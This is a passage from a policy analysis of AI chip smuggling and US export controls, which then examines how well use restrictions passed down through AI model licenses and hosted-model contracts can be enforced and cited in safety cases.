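Nvidia also checks customers itself. Epoch AI quotes an account of a broker calling himself William, who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the deal's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the visit apparently did not prevent the smuggling.

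Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, is a much bigger customer. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia cataloged the servers at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI takes these figures from a Bloomberg investigation.

The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, which does not prove diversion. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China. Nvidia could reduce the uncertainty by matching the serial numbers it shipped against those it found. By comparison, Switzerland stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon after its inspectors could not account for 31 guns.

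It is also unclear who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A seller cannot tell from such a company's end-use assurance who controls the company.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom the reports described as a suspected Chinese agent. AP could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). The reports also credit her with helping to broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

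Megaspeed responded that it takes its duties under American export law "extremely seriously". PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that it has hired outside lawyers to lead an internal investigation. The company says Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). On the day Jensen Huang resigned, the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed.

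This raises the question of whether Nvidia's staff could have checked this customer as strictly as any other, though it doesn't show where the 50,000 GPUs are. American officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's customer checks even before the scandal, according to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026). In a statement quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, Nvidia argued that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than sales of jetliners or pickup trucks. On November 30, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board, according to EconoTimes.

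### How many chips?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways and combined the results:

- **From the leaks.** They listed publicly alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has detected. The result is 530,000.
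- **From the market.** They multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result is 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A simplified version of the calculation shows what this does. Count three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases, and the sum is about 191,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that is accurate, 153,000 remain, and

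total smuggled = 153,000 ÷ share detected.

| Share detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

These three figures cover nearly all of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from a number that nobody has measured.

Two earlier estimates are similar in scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market method from CNAS.

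Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but Malaysia may also have recorded some servers as exports to an intermediate stop. C4ADS searched shipping records and found 50 consignments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The group expects that this greatly understates the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents.

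The prosecutions can't show how often buyers break the end-use assurances they sign for AI chips. Calculating that rate would require the number of chips sold under such assurances, which no one has published, and the number diverted, which the prosecutions reveal only in part. The prosecutions are also a skewed sample. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89% of Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, so a single acquittal or well-documented inventory could change the total drastically. The list also leaves out honest buyers and most of the dishonest buyers whom careful sellers turned away.

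The cases show that a signed assurance, even one backed by a visit from the seller, did not stop a buyer who was willing to lie on a large scale.

### A license for five more countries

On November 19, 2026, BIS put a new rule into force without the usual advance consultation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains the main changes.

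Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged the risk of diversion there to be "higher-than-normal". Sales to recipients headquartered in the United States, including foreign subsidiaries of American companies, are exempt, but the seller must report them to BIS.

The second change concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allowed this before the rule. Now a supplier needs a license, wherever the data center is, if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

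The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a total processing performance of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that work as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

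| Situation | What the government requires beyond the buyer's statement |
|---|---|
| Chips for a local company in one of the five countries | A license before shipment |
| Chips for a US-headquartered company in one of the five | A report from the seller |
| Chips for a data center that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | A license, in any country |
| A data center that starts serving such companies later | A license for the change of use, even if the owner took no part in the original export |
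| A data center that already served them before the rule | A license within 90 days, or possible limits on future exports |

The fourth situation is the most relevant to a chain of resellers because the restriction stays with the chips. A company that buys them secondhand in Kuala Lumpur is bound by it even if it signed nothing. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. A supplier would be unlikely to meet that standard just by filing a statement from Megaspeed.

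The license requirement would have made the Los Angeles method harder. An exporter who falsely lists Malaysia as the destination now still has to apply to BIS and name the recipient. BIS might also have asked what Company-1 meant to do with $2.5 billion worth of servers. But it would have had to verify the answer, and it can visit only a small share of buyers.

The exclusion for American companies may be a weak point. In November, CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Janford Realtor was also an American company, and one of its owners was a U.S. citizen. Much will depend on whether BIS checks who is behind a company as well as where it is headquartered, and on what it does with the sellers'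 reports. Smugglers can also change routes, and India, which C4ADS identified as a smuggling route, is not among the five countries.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it. The rule also formally withdrew most of a January 2025 regulation, including its controls on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS had already stopped enforcing that regulation.

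### Checking a chip's location from a distance

All these requirements depend on people reporting truthfully where the chips are. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), quoting Reuters, reports that American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some suspicious shipments. A tracker in a crate is of little use after someone unpacks the server, so several researchers and lawmakers want the chip itself to provide evidence of its location.

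The leading proposal uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time *t* between sending and receiving sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (300,000 km per second × *t*) ÷ 2.

Suppose a buyer says that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in Singapore. If a chip replies within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A quick reply therefore rules out China, but a slow one is inconclusive because network congestion also causes delays. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that satellite positioning would not work as well, since the signals hardly penetrate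 a data center and are easy to fake.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that companies could soon introduce location verification through software alone, at fairly low cost. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a more recent assessment from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is cautiously favorable. CSET expects the system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It considers the cost feasible but not trivial, and warns that the method's serious shortcomings have had too little attention. It recommends combining the location signals with physical inspections and having a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That knowledge is now scattered among sellers who may each know only their own customer.

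The Super Micro case shows why authenticated replies from chips would help and why inspections would still be needed. A dummy server has no working chip, so it could not have sent an authenticated reply. But Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, and a real server doesn't reply when it's unplugged either. Months without a reply from thousands of expensive servers would have been a good reason to visit, and an inspector could then have asked for a few to be plugged in.

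Even a perfect system for verifying location would test only one of the three promises in an end-use assurance. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for. A GPU in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass the location check every time. To enforce the new limit on remote access, BIS would need the data center's customer records.

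Another objection, from Joseph Hoefer in Tech Policy Press, is that location tracking would create new security weaknesses and impose heavy costs on trustworthy American firms while doing little to hold back Chinese developers. He prefers better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. Vetting and oversight are necessary, but they failed at Super Micro. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The main bill, the Chip Security Act, does not require a kill switch, and supporters at the CAIS Action Fund point out that its text says it cannot be interpreted as requiring one. The concern about new security weaknesses is harder to dismiss, because attackers can study any function that responds to outside signals.

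The feasibility of chip tracking is less disputed than the public debate suggests. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

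Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so the mechanism need not use signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that audits should be random or at very short notice so that the buyer can't prepare for them. The dummy servers support this point, though Rehman has no legal background.

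The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December. Until Congress acts, no American law requires an exported AI chip to show where it is.

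## How far does this record apply to use restrictions passed down with AI models?

Some AI developers try to control the use of their models much as exporters control goods, with contract terms that each customer must pass on. A developer may publish a model's weights for people to download and run themselves, or keep the model on its own or a cloud company's servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The restrictions can be similar in both cases, but the developer's power to enforce them is very different.

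### Licenses that travel with the weights

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers a family of downloadable language models. A company that distributes one of them, a modified version, or a product containing either must "provide a copy of this Agreement" with it. The agreement incorporates a separate acceptable use policy. Anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model agrees to be bound, and Meta may terminate the license if they break any term. The holder must then delete the model, but this relies on compliance by someone who has already broken the agreement.

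On paper, every later holder of the model's weights answers to Meta. Under the EU's Article 12g, by contrast, a later buyer normally owes its promise only to the company that sold it the goods. Copyright may also help Meta with the problem that defeated Dunlop in 1915. Selfridge did not need Dunlop's permission to sell tires it owned, but people generally need permission to copy a copyrighted work, and the owner can sue a copier who never signed anything. This helps Meta only if the law treats weights as a copyrighted work, which is open to dispute because a training process produces them. Meta would also have to find the copier before it could enforce its rights.

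One of Meta's restrictions resembles a limit on destination. For models that handle images as well as text, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the license from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, though not from end users of products that contain the models. But a programmer in Germany can download a model file that someone else has posted online without going through customs.

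Responsible AI Licenses contain a more explicit flow-down clause. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a post by the initiative behind them, defines these licenses as requiring downstream terms to include at least the same use restrictions. The version from BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, lists 13 restricted uses, such as exploiting minors, impersonating people without their consent, and giving medical advice. These restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the model or a derivative. The licensee must also give recipients a copy of the license and require its users to comply. The clause applies even when a company only hosts the model for others, and when it trains another model to imitate it.

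In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, Mitchell (2023) questions how far the licence's drafters meant to pursue unethical uses and how far they meant to express concern about them. The doubt is reasonable because the licence does not require a holder to monitor its customers, keep a list of them or report a breach. The European Commission's template for Article 12g, by contrast, calls for a buyer of machine tools to set up monitoring and report problems.

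Two large developers have recently released models with no use restrictions to pass down. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* incorporate a list of prohibited uses, but Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announces that the newer models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not limit what people use the software for. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta chose the same license for a model it released in August. Llama 4 and many other models remain under licenses that restrict use.

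### Contracts for hosted models

Anthropic lets other companies build products on its Claude models. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, a "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and may not resell the service without approval. It must answer reasonable requests for information, including those to verify its identity and use. If an outsider sues Anthropic because one of the customer's users broke the usage policy, the customer must defend the claim and pay any judgment. Anthropic may suspend the whole account if it reasonably believes that any user is breaking the rules.

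Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is meant to apply to people who get Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and to the end users of products built on Claude. It bans some uses, such as designing weapons, and sets conditions on others. If software suggests a diagnosis, for example, a qualified person must review the diagnosis before the patient relies on it, and the patient must know that AI was involved.

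Companies pass on notice of the policy in several ways. When Anthropic sells to the US government through the reseller Carahsoft, terms are attached to the customer's order with Carahsoft. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require a company that buys Claude for its staff to tell them that the policy applies. Databricks, a data company that offers other developers' models, links to the relevant licenses and policies in a table and makes its customers responsible for complying with them.

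OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain an explicit flow-down clause for a feature that creates synthetic voices. A customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and "must require End Users to comply" with the same rules. For OpenAI's models in general, the customer must ensure that end users follow OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's earlier services agreement (2025) forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts.

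These contracts have the same legal gap as Article 12g. Under a business agreement from xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, a customer's end users have no direct contract with xAI, and the customer is responsible for each of them. The gap matters less for a hosted model than for a milling machine, because the developer can block a user without having to sue.

### How often the restrictive license disappears

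Much of the trade in downloadable models takes place in public, so researchers can follow it. Developers share models and datasets on a site called Hugging Face, and programmers publish applications on another, GitHub. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced what they call license drift from one to the other:

1. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face in April 2025.
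2. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned them.
3. They analyzed the structure of the code to confirm that each program actually ran the model. This gave them about 136,000 code repositories using 6,999 models.
4. They scanned the license and notice files in each repository.
5. They sorted the licenses into categories and checked whether the model's license was compatible with the application's, using a standard table to which they had added rules for AI licenses.

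Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 128,568 (35.5%) had a license conflict. In nearly all of these, the model's license imposed conditions but the application had a permissive license, which lets people do almost anything as long as they give credit. The 35.5% understates the problem for restricted models, because many models in the sample were permissively licensed and had no restrictions to lose. When the model had an AI-specific license, only 0.4% of applications kept a license of that kind.

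These findings concern license labels, and a changed label is not always a breach. An application's license covers its own code. If a program downloads a Llama model from Hugging Face when it runs, the program does not contain the model, and the user can still find Meta's terms on the download page. The researchers count this as a conflict because AI licenses commonly require applications to include the original terms. When they applied the European Union's compatibility table instead, the share of conflicts fell to 3.2%. They object that the EU table has no rules for AI licenses, which is a good reason to prefer their own table here. But the 35.5% is still better evidence of how often a restriction disappears from the stated license than of how often someone violates it. It does not measure misuse, since a program that uses Llama to teach chess can drop the license without being used for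 anything the license forbids.

The losses also seem to come more from habit than from fraud. For 86.4% of the conflicts, the researchers' software could suggest another license that would have satisfied the model's terms. A programmer can drop an AI license by picking the usual license for a new project, without the false certificate that a trafficker needs to divert rockets.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, examined 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. AI-specific licenses were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a license, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known license had dropped the label. Both figures are very low, and the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% does not show an improvement because the samples and methods differ.

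Copyleft licenses, which require derived software to stay open under the same terms, survived that step much more often, at 39%. The researchers point out that programmers have had tools to flag copyleft components for decades, but have no comparable tools for AI licenses. Some of the 39% may be coincidence, since a programmer may choose a copyleft license for unrelated reasons. Still, the contrast suggests that restrictions survive more often when software checks for them automatically.

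Neither study covers private contracts between companies, where lawyers may take more care. The second study covers only the 7% or so of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data.

### Four transfers

Losses add up along a chain. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a cloud company, which supplies a software firm, which supplies a consultancy, which installs an application in a clinic. The developer's contract requires a doctor to review every diagnosis. The clause has to survive four transfers, and if each keeps it with probability 0.9, it reaches the clinic with probability

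0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

About a third of such clinics would never see the rule, although every company in the chain is fairly reliable.

| Chance of keeping the clause at each transfer | After one transfer | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4.2%, the survival rate for AI-license labels | 4.2% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |

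The multiplication is exact if 0.9 is the chance that a company passes the clause on once it has received it. It can give the wrong answer if 0.9 is an average across companies, because careful companies tend to deal with each other. Suppose that in 80% of chains every company always passes the clause on, and in the other 20% each company does so half the time. The average is still 0.9, but the clause reaches the end in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or 81%, of chains.

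The 2026 study suggests that failures cluster. In chains where every dataset, model and application had a declared license, 23.9% lost a license category only at the first step, 5.5% only at the second and 8.1% at both. Of the chains that lost a category at the first step, 25% lost one again at the second, compared with 8% of the others. If the steps were independent, those two shares would be equal. Many of the chains share the same few popular datasets and models, which probably explains part of the difference.

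Shared suppliers also make failures cluster across chains. If the cloud company leaves the clause out of its standard contract, it will be missing for all its customers. Jewitt and colleagues found this pattern in a related failure, where a dataset with no declared license is used in a model whose label suggests that the rights are settled. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases. One of them, the image collection ImageNet-1K, was used in 243 models, which were in turn used in 1,709 applications.

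The assumption of independence fails in a more worrying way when users choose their supplier. Someone who wants the model for a forbidden purpose will look for a seller that doesn't ask about its use, so the average chain is a poor guide to the one that person will use. If a developer has ten separate chains, each with a 66% chance of delivering the clause, the chance that all ten deliver it is about 1.5%.

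Some users who receive the clause may still ignore it. Suppose 100 clinics would skip the doctor's review if nobody told them not to. If the clause reaches 66 of them and a third of those obey, 22 change their behavior and the other 78 still skip the review. The one-third, like the 0.9, is invented because nobody has published a figure for either.

### Five differences from exported goods

| | Exported goods | Downloaded weights | Hosted model |
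|---|---|---|---|
| Public license and criminal law behind the promise | Often both | Usually neither; the developer has to sue | Usually neither, though some breaches also violate export or sanctions law |
| A countable object | Yes, often with a serial number | No; all copies are identical | Accounts and requests, which the host can log |
| Cost of copying | Usually high | Almost nothing | High for the model itself, lower for an imitation trained on its answers |
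| Seller's view of use | An occasional visit | None after the download | Requests and answers, unless an intermediary holds them |
| Power to cut off supply | Future shipments, parts and service | Future versions only | Access to the model itself, at any time |

For downloaded weights, nearly every difference makes the promise weaker than an export assurance. Swiss inspectors in Lebanon could count the guns and see that most were missing, but a developer can't check a downloaded model this way, because a company that has secretly given away a copy still has its own. Smuggling AI servers allegedly required thousands of dummy servers and a warehouse to display them in, whereas a model can be copied onto a hard drive. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse of its model "remotely or otherwise", but that right is of little use once the model runs on a computer that doesn't contact the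 licensor.

Model licenses may be violated far less often than the diversion cases suggest. The export record comes largely from wars, embargoes and smuggling, where buyers had strong reasons to lie and often had government money, while most people who download a model don't want to do anything the license forbids. A low rate of violations is reassuring for common, minor misuses, but much less so for a use that would do great harm if even one person succeeded, because that person can easily get a copy.

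A developer that hosts its model is much better placed than an exporter to enforce use restrictions. BIS officers have to travel to each check, whereas software can examine every request to a model as it arrives. Anthropic describes such monitoring and safeguards that block some answers immediately, and says it may warn users or slow, suspend or terminate their access. The developer can thus withdraw access that a customer already has, while an exporter's main remedy is to refuse the next sale.

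This advantage has limits. A developer sees the words of a request but often not its purpose. The clinic's software might send a list of symptoms without indicating whether a doctor will read the reply. A developer also can't take back an answer once the customer has it. A user who has lost one account can try to open another or buy access from an unauthorized reseller. Anthropic's policy forbids both, as well as using Claude's answers to train another model without permission. A model trained that way would be outside Anthropic's control, much like downloaded weights.

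Intermediaries can also keep the developer from seeing how customers use a model. Under terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic received data on how much customers used the model but not the content of their requests (Anthropic, 2024). Under an older contract for Amazon's cloud, Anthropic received similar data and was also notified when somebody submitted harmful content. Current arrangements may differ, but under terms like these the developer relies on the cloud company to notice misuse, much as a manufacturer relies on its distributor.

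### What a safety case can infer

A developer may want to cite its use restrictions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In the clinic example, the claim might be that patients rarely receive a diagnosis from the model without a doctor having reviewed it. How much the clause supports this claim depends on the evidence that comes with it.

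A signed contract clause alone shows that the developer told its direct customer about the rule and kept the right to act on a breach. It does not show that the clinic received the rule or follows it. The rest of the safety case should therefore assume that unreviewed diagnoses happen about as often as they would without the clause, and establish whether the model is accurate enough for that to be acceptable. It may be fair to assume a small reduction where the direct customer is also the user and has a reputation to lose, but the safety case should assume none for a user who is prepared to lie.

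**The developer can add customer checks to the clause.** Before giving access, it can verify who the customer is, whether the customer's business fits the stated use, and whether the customer's own contracts contain the clause. If the developer reads every contract down to the clinic's, it can see whether the clause survived all four transfers. These checks support a claim about who has access and what they have promised, at least on the day of the check.

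The chip cases show that the reliability of a check depends heavily on who does it and how. Two companies stopped a suspicious order by looking for the customer, while Super Micro's auditors allegedly counted dummy servers. A safety case should therefore state who carried out the checks and whether they stood to gain from the sale. It should also report how well the checks work. A developer could measure this by having colleagues apply under false identities and counting how many are accepted.

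Some developers already combine customer checks with technical limits. Anthropic blocks certain cybersecurity and biology requests by default and runs programs that adjust these safeguards for approved customers. This works more like an export license than an end-use statement, because customers don't get the capability until they pass the check.

**A clause with observed compliance.** The strongest evidence comes from watching what users do. Suppose the developer reviews *n* accounts chosen at random and finds no violations, and that a review catches a violation with probability *d* when there is one. With 95% confidence, the share of accounts in violation is then below roughly

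3 ÷ (*n* × *d*).

If reviewers examine 3,000 accounts and find no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1%, assuming they would catch every violation. If they would catch only half, the limit is 0.2%, which could mean 2,000 violators in a service with a million accounts. That might be acceptable if the violation is unreviewed advice about a sore throat, but not if it is help with a biological weapon.

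The figure also applies only to the accounts in the sample and the period of the review. If the developer can't see the traffic that goes through a cloud company, the safety case has to cover those users separately. Reviewers may also need evidence from outside the logs. To find out whether doctors review diagnoses, for example, they would probably have to question or visit some clinics, which would raise the same difficulties as end-use checks.

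In this third kind of argument, the monitoring provides most of the evidence. The clause still matters because it sets out the rule for users and gives the developer the right to ask questions and suspend an account. But if a developer has a monitoring clause and never reports what the monitoring found, readers have little more evidence than a clause alone would give them.

A developer can rarely get beyond the second kind for downloaded weights. It can check people before the first download, but not those who receive copies from them. It can search the internet for reported misuse, but finding none would be weak evidence that there was none, because most use happens on private computers. A safety case for publishing weights should therefore assume that somebody will try each forbidden use the model is capable of.

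### Do imperfect promises still deter?

Supporters of these licenses can reply that a restriction can be useful even if it doesn't prevent all misuse. The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, part of a community handbook on data science, describes the pass-down duty as a way to dissuade people from misusing derivative models. A clause may also make misuse more expensive, and it gives the developer grounds to act later. These benefits are real but vary a great deal with the kind of user and how the model is supplied.

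Deterrence works best on organizations that are easy to find and have something to lose. A hospital group or a listed software company would probably honor a license much as Germany honored its promise to Switzerland over the Gepard ammunition, and may avoid forbidden uses on its lawyers' advice even if nobody checks. Such companies account for much of AI use, so a clause may prevent many ordinary violations. It will do little to stop a criminal group or a user who never received the clause.

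Violating the restrictions on a hosted model takes modest extra effort. A banned customer needs a new account, another means of payment and perhaps a false identity, and has to keep its requests from looking suspicious. Violating the restrictions on downloaded weights takes almost none. An arms trafficker has to buy or forge a certificate, but anyone can pass on a Llama model and leave out the text file that contains its license.

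Later enforcement does happen when the violator is visible. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 Milan judgment that a company lost its open-source license by breaking the terms, which made its commercial distribution copyright infringement. They also discuss Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under a permissive label without the rights holders' permission. Anthropic and other companies trained models on it. When authors sued Anthropic, a federal court found that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026.

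These cases show that a false or ignored license can become very expensive years later. But they concern copying by identifiable companies, and outsiders could discover that copying from a product or a dataset. A forbidden use such as secret surveillance may leave no public trace. Contract damages may also be small. Anthropic generally limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from the duty to cover outside claims, so most customers probably have more to fear from losing access than from damages. Jewitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about public licenses, and advise rights holders who need compliance to add contract terms or restrict who can download the model.

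A safety case can count deterrence if it includes evidence of how large the effect is, and a developer that hosts its own model could collect some. It could remind a random half of its accounts of the rules and tell them that it monitors compliance, then compare the two halves' violation rates over the following months. An exporter would need hundreds of inspections abroad to run the same test. A developer that has published its weights could not run it, because it has no list of who holds copies.
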